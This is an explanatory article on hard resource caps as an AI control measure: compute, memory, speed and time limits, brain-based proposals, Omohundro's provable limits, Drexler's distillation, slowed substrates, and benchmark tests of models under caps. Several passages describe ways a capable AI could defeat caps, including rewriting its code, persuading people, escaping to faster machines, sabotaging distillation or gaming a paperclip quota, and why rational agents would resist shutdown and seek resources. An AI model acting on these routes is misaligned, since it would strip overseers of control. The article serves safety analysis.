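# Hard resource caps as an AI safety measure

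## What is a resource cap, and what is it meant to prevent?

A resource cap is a fixed limit on the computing resources an AI system may use, such as the number of operations it performs, the speed of its processor, the data it holds in memory, or how long it runs. Companies routinely set such limits to control costs. The safety proposal is to use hard caps, which apply whatever the system is trying to do, to prevent a capable system from becoming dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), treated the idea as one of several ways to control a machine far more intelligent than people. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, gave the first detailed list of caps for a single system. Other proposals would have governments cap computation by law.

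For example, two organisations have run GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, under both tight and loose limits. The test of limited memory used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives results for two set-ups. In one, the model could carry forward only the notes it had written for itself. In the other, the software preserved the model's internal reasoning between turns and condensed the record when it grew long. Astra's best score was 62.7% with notes alone and 99.9% with its reasoning preserved.

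ARC Prize repeated both set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much the model reasons before it moves. Scores stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% when the reasoning was preserved, but ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with notes alone. The runs with less memory also cost more at every level ($26,098 against $17,332 at the highest), so limiting one resource increased the use of another.

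An earlier test by the developer suggests a reason. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the same games in a set-up that discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again each turn, and it scored 13.3%. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in making its own settings look good, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra are consistent with this result.

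*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) limited both time and spending when it tested Astra on 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra had one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of work. It settled two under these limits, and three more with larger budgets and repeated attempts. The larger budgets may not fully explain the difference, because the researchers also varied the software around the model and tried some conjectures more often than others. Still, every solution to the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so the original budget would have prevented them all. The 72-hour limit had little effect because the money ran out first.

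### The resources and their units

Caps have been proposed for eight resources. Several of the units below are based on the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic.

| Resource | What the cap limits | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | All the calculation spent on producing a model | FLOP |
| Inference compute | The calculation spent on running the finished model | FLOP, per answer or per task |
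| Operations per second | How much calculation the hardware does each second | FLOP/s |
| Clock speed | How many cycles a processor steps through each second | Hertz (Hz) |
| Working memory | Data the system holds ready for use at one moment | Bytes; for language models often tokens (fragments of words) |
| Storage | Data the system keeps for later | Bytes |
| Search budget | Options or reasoning steps the system may examine before it answers | A plain count |
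| Running time | How long the system may work before it must stop | Seconds |

The table leaves out money because a dollar budget limits compute only indirectly, through a price that can be wrong. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Adamczewski and Bloom ran their test, so their software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half the true ones. Attempts that hit the $300 limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. The researchers noticed and corrected the scores afterwards, but although nobody had tried to get round the cap, it had allowed nearly twice as much computation during the run as they intended.

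Operations per second and clock speed are rates. Training compute and inference compute are totals. The difference matters a great deal for safety, and one line of arithmetic shows it:

total operations = operations per second × seconds of running × number of machines

A speed cap does not limit how much a machine computes in total. At a cap of 10^17 operations per second, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote from Bostrom as an upper estimate for the human brain, one machine can do about 8.6 × 10^21 operations in a day and about 3.2 × 10^24 in a year. A cap of 10^22 total operations would stop that machine after about 28 hours, but it would not limit speed. A machine a hundred times faster would reach the same cap in under 17 minutes, so the people in charge would have about a day less in which they might notice a problem.

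The two kinds of limit can also work together. Astra's quickest disproof of one of the Erdős conjectures, number 74, took 5 hours of working time, and another took 15. If all of that time was computation, hardware running at a tenth of the speed would take 50 hours and 150 hours. The slower hardware alone would only delay the disproofs, but adding a 72-hour limit on running time would prevent the longer one from finishing.

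Clock speed is an especially doubtful measure of ability. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, again following Bostrom, write that neurons peak at about 200 Hz, while a modern microprocessor runs at roughly 2 GHz, which makes the brain's components ten million times slower. The brain compensates by working in parallel, since 5 × 10^14 synapses each acting 200 times a second would produce 10^17 operations per second. Wilks (2019) argues that in machines, too, enough parallel processing can always make up for raw speed, and that pattern recognition depends more on a large memory with good retrieval. A cap on clock speed alone would therefore leave a designer free to add more processors.

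### Limiting what a system can do, and leaving its goals alone

Bostrom treats the control of advanced AI as a problem about hired agents. Someone who pays an agent to find a house cannot easily check how hard the agent looked, and the agent mainly wants the fee. In John Danaher's summary of the chapter, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the engineers who build an advanced AI are in the house-buyer's position and have two general remedies. Motivation selection means giving the system goals that suit its makers, and capability control means limiting what it can do, whatever its goals. Bostrom holds that engineers would need to apply either remedy before the system became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be impossible to restrain.

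*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must hold together for an accident to happen. In this tree, catastrophe requires both that containment fails and that the system's goals are unsafe. In this model, a cap that holds prevents the catastrophe even if the developers got the goals wrong, which is the appeal of having both safeguards. But the tree doesn't include probabilities, and the cap and safe goals may not be independent, because a system with unsafe goals is the kind that would have a reason to defeat its cap.

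Bostrom's chapter covers four kinds of capability control. Boxing restricts the channels between the system and the outside world. Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that it has reason to cooperate. Tripwires are tests and detectors that trigger a shutdown when they find a warning sign. Stunting limits the system itself, by giving it slow hardware, less memory or a narrow range of data. Resource caps are the form of stunting that limits hardware and computation. Unlike a tripwire, a cap takes effect even if nobody recognises a warning sign.

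The IEET summary describes a dilemma with stunting. A system stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, but one stunted too little may be clever enough to overcome its handicap. A cap can succeed only if the system becomes useful at a lower level of resources than the level at which it becomes dangerous, and only if the person who sets the cap can find the gap between the two. A hardware cap also limits all of a system's abilities at once, so a system with enough resources to be useful for chemistry may already be dangerous at breaking into computers.

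Finding the gap may also be harder than lowering a setting until the system seems weak enough, because less reasoning does not always mean a lower score. In ARC Prize's results for Astra with notes alone, the score was 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none", 17.5% at "low", and 38.6% at "medium". Lowering the effort from "low" to "none" therefore doubled the score, though this may be a quirk of one benchmark.

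*Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, raises a different objection. Stunting, like boxing and tripwires, seems only to stall a superintelligence. It gives nobody a way to use the system safely at full capacity, and a less careful developer can overtake the capped system with an uncapped one. The guide compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for something better. The guide adds that this view may be too pessimistic, because a controlled system might be almost as useful as one that shares its makers' goals, or might at least help them reach a more stable situation. The objection is strongest against a cap that only one developer adopts.

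### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The relevant cap depends on how a system surpasses people. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is strongest on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do things other animals cannot.

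Resource caps most directly address danger that comes from speed. If a system is dangerous because it can do a year of human thinking in an afternoon, a limit on its operations per second removes the cause of the danger. The same limit does little about a collective of machines, because a thousand machines can each stay within it. A cap on a collective has to limit the number of machines or their total computation.

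A cap that pushes a developer to run more systems instead of faster ones still has some benefit, if the reading-group guide is right about how the two compare. A collective needs a task that can be split into parallel parts, loses effort to communication between those parts, and makes no single member faster. A person working ten times faster than normal would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

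The quality of an AI's thinking is harder to limit with resource caps than its speed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, who favour hardware limits, concede that an AI held to human speed by its hardware could still be qualitatively superintelligent, and they assume that separate software restrictions would have to prevent this. A cap on training compute is the most likely to affect quality, since models acquire their abilities in training. Limits on working memory may affect it too. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning while playing a game, the model played faster. It also got better at learning as the game went on and at following a coherent strategy, which looks more like a change in quality than in speed.

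A superintelligence of any one of the three forms could in time develop the other two, and so could eventually carry out the same tasks. Bostrom calls this indirect reach. For example, a fast system of ordinary quality might use its speed to design a higher-quality one. A cap aimed at only one form therefore also has to hold against the other two, or the same danger could arise indirectly.

### What a cap could achieve

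The most ambitious aim of a cap is to keep a system below a dangerous level. Barrett and Baum count "takeoff limits" as a form of containment. These are measures that stop an AI from starting to improve itself, or stop its successors from continuing until they are superintelligent. A cap used this way must be set below level D in Bostrom's dilemma, which requires knowing roughly where D is.

A more modest aim is to slow a system down so that people can react. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid progress in AI would force decisions much faster than human institutions can handle, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error. A speed cap addresses that worry. Its designer needs to know how quickly the people in charge can notice a problem and act, but not where danger begins. The cap only gives people time, so if nobody is watching, a slow system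 with harmful goals will eventually do the same harm as a fast one.

A cap might also make a system's behaviour easier to bound. A program limited to examining a thousand options before it answers will examine no more than that, whether its goals are good, bad or unknown. Adamczewski and Bloom could work out before they started that 68 attempts of at most 72 hours each would take no more than 4,896 hours of working time, without predicting how Astra would approach the mathematics. They could not have worked out how much Astra would get done within that limit. Bloom had picked the conjectures for their difficulty and interest, but Astra's cheapest disproof of number 74 cost $47.

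## Which caps have been proposed for a single AI system?

Trazzi and Yampolskiy base their caps on the human brain. They want an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, to be no more capable than an average person. They reason that a machine with a person's memory and speed should not greatly exceed a person's abilities. They later shortened the argument and corrected part of it in *Artificial Stupidity* (2020).

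Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, suggested in 2011 that developers begin with a system whose limits they can prove mathematically. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), Drexler proposed limiting the information a system holds. In the forum post *Slowed ASI*, Lester Leong proposed running a very capable system on a physical medium too slow for it to outpace people.

| Proposal | What it caps | Value | Danger it addresses |
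|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi and Yampolskiy | Storage | 10^7 bits suggested; more than 10 GB "unsafe" | An AI with all human knowledge at hand |
| | Working memory | Two or three 64-bit addresses of stored items | An AI that thinks faster than people |
| | Speed of memory access | Slower than human recall; no figure | The same |
| | Time to process and choose | About 100 ms for a complex image; longer for harder choices | The same |
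| | Operations per second | No more than a human brain, at most 10^17 | The same |
| Omohundro | Hardware, resources and types of self-improvement | None | An AI that gathers resources and resists shutdown |
| Drexler | Information a system starts with, learns from and keeps | None | An AI that knows enough about the world to carry out plans of its own |
| *Slowed ASI* | Speed of the physical medium | Slower than human thought; no figure | Self-improvement too fast for people to stop |

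### Limits copied from the human brain

Trazzi and Yampolskiy begin with storage. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 5,000 potential connections (synapses) each, or 5 × 10^14 synapses. If every synapse stores one bit, the brain holds 5 × 10^14 bits. They set the upper limit at 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. They acknowledge that neuroscientists do not know how synapses encode information. Some synapses can hold several bits, and they do not all work independently. Their follow-up starts from 10^14 synapses but still gives 10^15 bits as the maximum.

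Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend far less storage than the brain has, because a well-designed AGI might store knowledge much more concisely. Their figure comes from Alan Turing, who predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 would do well at the imitation game, now known as the Turing test (Turing, 1950). An average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote another passage, in which Turing calls a capacity of 10^7 "a very practicable possibility even by present techniques". They take this to mean that 10^7 bits would be enough to pass the test, and therefore enough for AGI.

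This looks like a misreading. Turing seems to have meant that engineers in 1950 could build a store of that size. In the same passage he says he would be surprised if the game required more than 10^9, a hundred times larger. Even that figure was a guess about a short conversation, so we can infer little from it about how much storage a generally intelligent machine needs.

The upper figure of 10 GB comes instead from the size of English Wikipedia, whose compressed text took up about 12 GB when the paper was written and was growing by about 1 GB a year. The paper argues that a system with a permanent copy would have direct access to all human knowledge and so be qualitatively superintelligent. That seems too strong, since anyone with a phone can also consult Wikipedia. The cap would also achieve little if the system had an internet connection, because it could look up articles without storing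 them.

Anyone applying these numbers would first have to correct the units, because the paper uses "Mb" and "Gb" for both bits and bytes. 10^7 bits is 1.25 megabytes, not 10. The same confusion inflates the paper's estimate of what a brain's worth of hard disks would cost. At the 2017 price of $0.05 per gigabyte, the cost is $6,250, not about $50,000. A larger problem is that the higher recommended cap, 10 GB, is 8,000 times the lower one, 1.25 MB, and the paper gives no method for choosing a value in between.

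They address the objection that 1.25 MB of storage is too small because people take in far more than that just by looking around. By their figures, the eye could take in up to 576 megabytes in a glance, but they argue that a machine doesn't need such detail, because an image of 75 by 50 pixels is enough to recognise George W. Bush. They imagine a separate visual unit that shrinks each image before the AGI receives it. At one byte per pixel, 1.25 MB would hold about 330 of these images and nothing else, so the machine would still have to forget nearly everything it saw.

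For working memory, Trazzi and Yampolskiy rely on the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can hold about seven items in mind, give or take two. They imagine a machine with a long memory tape and a very short one, which would hold only two or three pointers, or addresses of items on the long tape. At 64 bits each, three pointers take up 192 bits. But a store of 10^7 bits needs addresses of only 24 bits, so a designer could fit eight pointers into the same space. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also set no limit on the size of the item at each address, which matters at least as much as the number of addresses.

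The machine would also have to retrieve data more slowly than a person does. The paper gives no figure for this cap because nobody has a clear estimate of how much information the brain retrieves per second. Ordinary hardware is probably too fast to meet it. At 100 MB per second, the paper's figure for a hard disk, a machine could read a 1.25 MB store from end to end 80 times a second.

Finally, they propose artificial delays. The brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, so the machine should also pause, and pause longer for larger or more complicated images. For decisions they suggest a rule modelled on Hick's law, a finding from psychology that the time people take to choose rises in a straight line with the entropy of the options. Entropy measures how uncertain the choice is:

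delay = a + b × H, where H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each option, and the designer would have to choose the constants a and b. Going from two equally likely options to 1,024 raises the entropy from 1 bit to 10 bits, so the variable part of the delay would grow only tenfold while the number of options grew 512-fold.

If the probabilities are the system's own, the rule would also slow down a more capable system less, because that system would be sure more often. When a system is 99% sure which of two moves is right, the entropy is less than a tenth of a bit and the delay almost disappears.

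### How well the brain works as a yardstick

A modern language model stores what it has learned as parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Developers often use 16 bits for each parameter, so 1.25 MB holds 625,000 parameters and 10 GB holds 5 billion. The largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have reached about a trillion parameters, or 2 terabytes. That is 200 times the 10 GB limit and 1.6 million times the 1.25 MB limit. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, such a model would be 50 times the 10 GB limit.

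The 10 GB limit would still admit a model with 4 billion parameters, which takes up 8 GB. Models of this size can converse and write simple programs. A cap set at the brain's estimated capacity, 125 terabytes, would leave room for about sixty models with a trillion parameters each. Only the caps based on a remark by Turing and on the size of Wikipedia would exclude a large model.

The limit on memory access would be much more severe for these systems. A conventional language model reads all its parameters for each token it produces. At hard-disk speed, the 8 GB model would take 80 seconds per token, or about 22 hours for a 1,000-token answer. Slow memory can therefore strongly limit speed even on a machine with a fast processor.

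Estimates of the brain's computing speed differ by a factor of a thousand. In *Power and Presence*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) based his estimate on the retina. Every second, the retina processes about ten images of a million points each. A computer vision program needs about 100 instructions per point to detect edges or motion in similar images, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Trazzi and Yampolskiy gave his figure as 100 MIPS, a million times too low, but their 2020 article has the right number.

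In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) reaches the higher estimate of 10^17 operations per second by counting synapses instead of scaling up from the retina. Bostrom and Moravec were both trying to forecast when computers would match people. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later studied the brain's FLOP/s for a similar reason. A high estimate is the cautious choice for a forecaster who wants to avoid predicting human-level AI too soon. With computers doubling in power every 12 to 18 months, a thousandfold error in the estimate would shift the predicted date by 10 to 15 years.

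Setting the cap at the high estimate is the riskier choice. If Moravec is right and a developer sets the cap at Bostrom's figure, the machine could run a human-level mind a thousand times faster than a person thinks, completing a year of human thinking in less than nine hours.

Even a cap at the lower estimate would give little protection on a narrow task. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to a fuller account of Moravec's argument from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Deep Blue's specialised chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a human brain. Moravec treats this as support for his yardstick, but it also shows that a cap far below the supposed human level could still allow a machine to beat the best human player at chess.

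Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognise that a machine with better algorithms could do more than a person with the same number of operations, because evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks and its methods may not be the most efficient. They conclude that a cap on operations is insufficient without a precise specification of the machine's structure and algorithms. They also expect the limits on storage and memory access to keep the machine well below 10^17 operations per second. The storage limit alone cannot do this, because a processor can work on the same few bytes repeatedly at full speed.

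They make a similar concession about clock speed. Copying the brain's rhythms would mean a processor running at around 10 Hz, and they doubt that a conventional computer could show human-level intelligence in real time at that speed. They suggest that researchers either measure how often the brain's processes refresh or build a computer that works more like a brain.

The second suggestion, like the rest of the scheme, rests on the assumption that the first AGI will use neural networks to imitate the parts of the human brain. The authors say that human limits would be hard to apply to a design that computes very differently. Today's language models use neural networks, but their developers did not build them to copy the brain's parts, so the authors' concession applies to them.

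Better measurements of people would help with only part of this. Trazzi and Yampolskiy call for a standard public collection of data on human limits, where AI researchers could look up the right value for a project. Such a collection could show how quickly people recall a fact, but not how much a machine with different algorithms would achieve at the same speed. According to the 2018 paper, simple measurement could also never complete the collection, because a full description of what people can and cannot do would be enough to pass an unrestricted Turing test. Writing that description is therefore at least as hard as building an AI that can answer any question as a person would.

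DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, met a small version of this difficulty with AlphaStar, its program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, AlphaStar beat the professional player MaNa five times in a row in December 2018. The following month, MaNa beat a version that had to view the map in a more human-like way. He won by exploiting its poor handling of its units, so this one match doesn't show that the new limit caused the defeat. Spectators also argued about how fair the matches were, even though everyone played the same game under the same rules.

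Trazzi and Yampolskiy add software measures because limited hardware will not stop an AGI from rewriting itself or buying computing power elsewhere. They suggest a rule against the AGI changing its own code, or encryption that makes changes harder. The AGI might also persuade a person to change the code, but they argue that a machine of human intelligence would lack the superhuman social skills to do so. This argument assumes that the other limits have worked. It also overestimates the social skill needed, since ordinary people often persuade each other to break rules.

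Other suggestions concern behaviour. The authors would give the AGI human biases, such as a preference for leaving things as they are and the planning fallacy, which would make it plan a takeover badly. They warn that biases can also produce irrational behaviour. Such biases are much harder to quantify than the hardware limits, and nobody could check them by measurement. A more practical suggestion is to record which processes run and how much computing power each task uses, in logs that the AGI cannot erase. A supervisor could then notice computation beyond what the assigned task should need.

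The paper lists several unsolved problems with its design. Keeping the machine from improving itself may be very difficult, and may conflict with corrigibility (letting people correct the system). A machine this constrained may not be generally intelligent. The design also offers no route to a safe superintelligence, because it works only by keeping the machine at or below human level.

### Starting from a system with provable limits

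Omohundro addresses how a limited system could become more powerful. He starts with a simplified model of a rational agent, which always chooses the action that best serves its goal, and derives that such agents resist being switched off, resist changes to their goals and seek more resources. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against strong opponents. It can't play while switched off and plays better with more computers, so it has reason to avoid shutdown and acquire computers even though nobody gave it either goal.

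Real machines cannot be fully rational in this sense, because it requires too much computation. If an agent looks N steps ahead, with S possible observations and A possible actions at each step, the number of calculations grows in proportion to N × S^N × A^N. With only two possible observations and two possible actions, a machine doing 10^17 operations per second could look 30 steps ahead in about six minutes, but 40 steps would take about 15 years, ignoring constant factors.

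Omohundro considers which kind of mind a designer would choose at each level of computing resources. With very little, the best choice is a fixed action or a simple response to a stimulus. With more, it becomes worth adding learning, then memory of past events, then deliberation, and eventually self-improvement. This is a reason to expect a resource cap to affect how a system thinks as well as how fast. But Omohundro gives no numbers, so a developer cannot use his scale to find where deliberation or self-improvement would begin.

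His safety plan asks for a mathematical proof that a program will:

- run only on specified hardware;
- use only specified resources;
- shut down reliably under specified conditions;
- improve itself only in specified ways;
- start no other computation that breaks these rules.

The last requirement matters because a program could otherwise obey its own cap while launching a second program without one.

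Developers would first build a limited system, S1, with these properties on ordinary hardware. They would use S1 to design better hardware and a successor, S2, with fewer constraints but stronger proofs. They would then use S2 to design S3. S1 would also help design a "global immune system" against dangerous AI, rules for how AI systems should treat each other and people, and a statement of human values for later systems to follow. Omohundro thinks people need this help because safety design has many subtle aspects, and smarter systems require deeper analysis.

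The first step is the riskiest. A proof is only as reliable as its model of the machine, and Omohundro notes that the hardware of the time was not designed to be modelled accurately. S1 has to run on that hardware, and every later system depends on S1's work. S1 also has to be clever enough to design safer computers but too limited to cause harm, and Omohundro gives no resource level at which both would be true. A later proposal does give a definite size, a machine with 512 KiB of memory, about which people might try to prove something.

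### Limiting what a system may learn and keep

Drexler accepts that a system may be superintelligent, and tries to control what it knows. He considers a case in which AI systems can already improve themselves rapidly, nobody understands their inner workings, and companies will use them whatever the risk. His main idea is to separate a system's ability to learn from what it has learned. A newborn, for example, can learn any language but knows no words.

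The method, which he calls distillation, would use an AI's ability to write better AIs. Normally the instruction would be to make the next system smarter. Drexler would instead ask for the smallest system that can still learn well:

Improve(initial AI, initial AI, smallest size that passes the learning tests) → distilled AI

The terms in the brackets are, in order, the system that does the rewriting, the system it rewrites, and the measure of success. Size here means minimum description length (the "MDL" of the title), roughly the length of the shortest complete description of the system. Distillation should remove a dictionary, a map, or a detailed plan for acting in the world, because each takes up space and does not help with learning in general.

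The developers then apply what Drexler calls knowledge metering. They give copies of the nearly empty learner only the material needed for one speciality, such as proving theorems or designing aircraft, and record everything they teach. A second distillation can remove whatever the finished specialist does not need, including its ability to learn more. After each task, the developers can restore the system to a saved state so that it keeps nothing from that task.

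Unlike the 10 GB cap, this approach limits memory by content rather than size. A specialist with 100 GB of chemistry data would break that cap but might be acceptable to Drexler. A system with 5 MB of advice on manipulating people would satisfy the cap but might be what Drexler wants to prevent. This more precise limit requires someone to judge which knowledge is dangerous. A computer can count the bytes a system receives or retains, but it cannot measure how much the system might work out from them.

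Drexler says that such inferences may be extraordinarily hard to judge when the material includes informal knowledge of the world. A problem in one field can also reveal facts about another. He is more confident that a system could not infer arbitrary facts, because no amount of intelligence would let it guess the vocabulary of a language it had never encountered.

If a hostile AI hid its plans inside parts of the system that distillation has to keep, Drexler argues, the process could replace a needlessly complicated part with a simpler one that does the same job, without anyone having to understand the original. He assumes that the ability to improve AI arrives before AI systems become dangerous agents, or that developers can return to an earlier saved version and repeat the work. If neither is true, the system doing the distillation may already have reasons to sabotage it.

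Combining specialists creates another risk. In Drexler's example of an engineering system, one specialist talks to the user, others generate and test designs, and another stores the successful ones. The group is useful because it can do what no single specialist can, but it may also have dangerous abilities that no specialist has alone. Drexler concludes that his techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, though he thinks they could widen the range of recognisably safe uses.

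Current language models make it harder to separate the ability to learn from knowledge of the world, as the plan requires. In 2015 Drexler described learning systems with a compact design that acquired their knowledge afterwards, from gigabytes of data. That is still true of a model before training. But much of a language model's skill at learning from instructions and examples comes from training on the same vast range of text that gives it knowledge of politics, computers and people. Whether anyone could remove most of that knowledge and keep the skill is an open question.

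### Running a capable system on a slow medium

Leong proposes limiting speed while leaving the quality of thought as high as possible. *Slowed ASI* (short for artificial superintelligence) treats total intelligence as the product of quality, speed and the number of agents working together, so a developer could increase quality and reduce speed by at least as much. Leong imagines a plant that takes 30 to 40 years to produce a theory as good as Einstein's relativity, which took Einstein about ten. People would get the theory and have time to examine each step.

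The formula is more an intuition than a measurement. The example shows its weakness, because the plant's theory is no easier to understand when it arrives slowly. If people cannot tell whether a piece of reasoning is harmful, extra time to examine it may not be enough.

Leong thinks slower chips would not be enough. Even a calculator from the 1960s multiplies faster than any person, and better algorithms might one day run a model as good as GPT-4 on a computer from the 1980s. A developer could also remove the limit from an ordinary chip, or move the system to another machine. Leong therefore looks for a medium with a physical limit on its speed, and suggests computers that work through DNA, oscillating chemical reactions, enzymes or the movement of molecules across membranes.

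A reader replied that it would be easier to slow the AI down on standard computers, and guessed that the exotic hardware was meant to stop the system spreading. The reader said such a system could still write a version of itself for ordinary computers, but that having to do so would be a large obstacle. Leong agreed that standard computers would be a good place to test the idea, but noted that they made escape easier. A slow medium may also have a high total capacity. Each step in a DNA computer is slow, but an enormous number of molecules can react at once.

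In *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* (2024), Leong reports a first test on standard computers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2023, played StarCraft II against the game's weakest built-in opponent. The model received written summaries of the game and answered with a list of actions, which took about six seconds on average. Leong then delayed the answers while the game kept running. The model won all ten games both at normal speed and when each answer took twice as long. It won seven of ten when an answer took about 25 seconds, two at 31 seconds, and none at 37 seconds.

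The opponent followed simple fixed rules, so in this setting a speed advantage was enough to beat a system with much broader abilities. But StarCraft rewards quick reactions, and slowness would not be the same handicap for a system that spent weeks writing a persuasive letter. One commenter also pointed out that the model had never learned to play slowly. A slow player can choose a strategy that needs fewer reactions, so a model that had practiced at that speed might lose less of its ability.

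After the test, Leong narrowed the claim, arguing that slow hardware alone only confines the AI and that a superintelligence would eventually escape to faster machines. In Leong's view, the slowdown is useful only if weaker but faster supervisors, whether people or other AI systems, can check the work as it proceeds. The StarCraft games did not test supervision, because the opponent was trying to win and did not need to understand what the model was doing.

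The plan also wouldn't limit the system's speed early in training. Leong expects developers to start training on modern hardware and move the system to the slow medium to finish its development, because training on the slow medium from the start could be impractical. After the move, the developers would still have a copy that could run at full speed.

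## Why might a low-level rule leave fewer loopholes than a high-level one?

Nearly all the caps described so far use units such as bits, seconds or operations. Engineers could instead give a machine the rule that people actually care about, such as "do not harm people". The reason for preferring the cruder rule is that a clever system should have fewer ways to obey its wording while defeating its purpose. Several authors have defended parts of this argument, but there seems to be no standard statement of the whole. Put together, it has three premises and a conclusion:

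1. People can measure a low-level quantity, such as a number of operations, without interpreting it.
2. Something outside the system can enforce a limit on that quantity.
3. Every plan needs computation, whether the plan is good or bad.
4. Therefore a limit on computation holds whatever the system wants.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to restrict the most powerful AI, writes in Keep the Future Human that compute is easy to quantify, account for and audit, with little ambiguity once there are good rules for counting it.

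Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, defend something like the premise about enforcement. They propose precise "guardrails" on what actions can occur and would require an AI to prove mathematically that the actions it recommends are safe. Cheap, reliable hardware could check the proof even if nobody understood how the AI worked. But their argument applies to any requirement people can state precisely. They also hold that an AGI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, which is a reason to limit actions rather than computation.

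*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) makes a more ambitious argument for ignoring a system's goals. It defines intelligence as a physical property that relates information processing to goal-directed work, and derives a notion of safety that does not depend on a system's design or on the meaning of its program. This theory is speculative, but the argument for caps does not need it, because a program stops when the machine stops running it under any theory of intelligence.

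The premise that a harmful plan needs computation is true but weak, because such a plan may need no more than a harmless one. A system that orders medicines for a hospital could do terrible damage by moving one decimal point, which takes far less computation than working out the right amounts. The conclusion is therefore only that having different goals doesn't let a system exceed an enforced limit, and the system may still be dangerous below that limit.

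### What a checker has to decide

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) gives the example of an AI whose goal is to keep a house clean. The AI also needs rules against harming visitors or damaging their property, because it could keep the house clean by eliminating the inhabitants or stopping them from entering. Suppose a cleaning robot locks the door while its owner is out, and someone has to check whether it has broken a rule.

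| Question for the checker | "Do not harm people" | "Use at most N operations" |
|---|---|---|
| What counts? | Whether a night outside is a harm or an inconvenience | Whether a multiplication followed by an addition is one operation or two |
| What does the rule cover? | The owner and guests, and perhaps a burglar | The robot's processors, and perhaps computers it uses elsewhere |
| Did the robot cause it? | Whether the owner would have been locked out anyway | Whether the operation ran on a machine the rule covers |
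| When can anyone check? | Often only afterwards | While the program is running |
| Are there exceptions? | Many, such as restraining an attacker | None |

The operations rule also needs some interpretation. Processors often multiply and add in a single step, which engineers usually count as two operations. If the cap is 10^22 operations, a machine that has taken 6 × 10^21 of these steps is 20% over the cap if each step counts as two operations, but well within it if each counts as one. The person writing the rule can settle this for every later case in one sentence, which isn't possible for "harm".

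Small changes to a rule about harm can also have large effects. In the discussion of failsafe rules described below, participants recall an Isaac Asimov story about a robot with a weakened version of his First Law, which forbids it to injure people but not to let them come to harm through inaction. A character worries that the robot could put a person in danger, knowing that it could rescue them, and then not do so.

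*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks ways of specifying what "safe" means, starting with human judges' intuitions at Level 1. Most current attempts to tell a language model not to harm people are at Level 2, where an AI whose workings are hidden interprets a specification in ordinary language. A cap on operations would fit at Level 3, where people write formal specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to express. A formal definition of harm would belong at Level 6, which covers comprehensive safety properties that take substantial effort to express formally. A cap is therefore more rigorous than the Level 2 attempts, but it covers much less.

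A cap with no exceptions can also do harm. A robot that reaches its cap while carrying a child out of a fire will stop in the fire. A person applying "do not harm people" would see at once that this was the wrong moment to stop, but the cap applies regardless of the circumstances. The designer could add an exception for emergencies, but someone would then have to decide what counts as an emergency.

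A rule stated in physical units can still require interpretation. One example is the rule "change the world by no more than N joules". A robot that turns off a power station by flipping a switch uses almost no energy itself but affects an enormous amount elsewhere. A checker would have to decide how much of this to attribute to the robot. A cap on operations avoids the problem because it limits what happens inside the machine, where a meter can count it, and not the machine's effects on everything else.

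### Rules that a capable system has reason to defeat

In 2011, users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, discussed the question *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* One reply imagines an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible but has a rule to make only 10,000 a day. The rule contains an exact number, but the AI could still get round it in several ways:

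- delete the rule;
- build other paperclip-making AIs that do not have the rule;
- make giant paperclips that break up into millions of smaller ones;
- spin the Earth so fast that a day lasts a fraction of a second.

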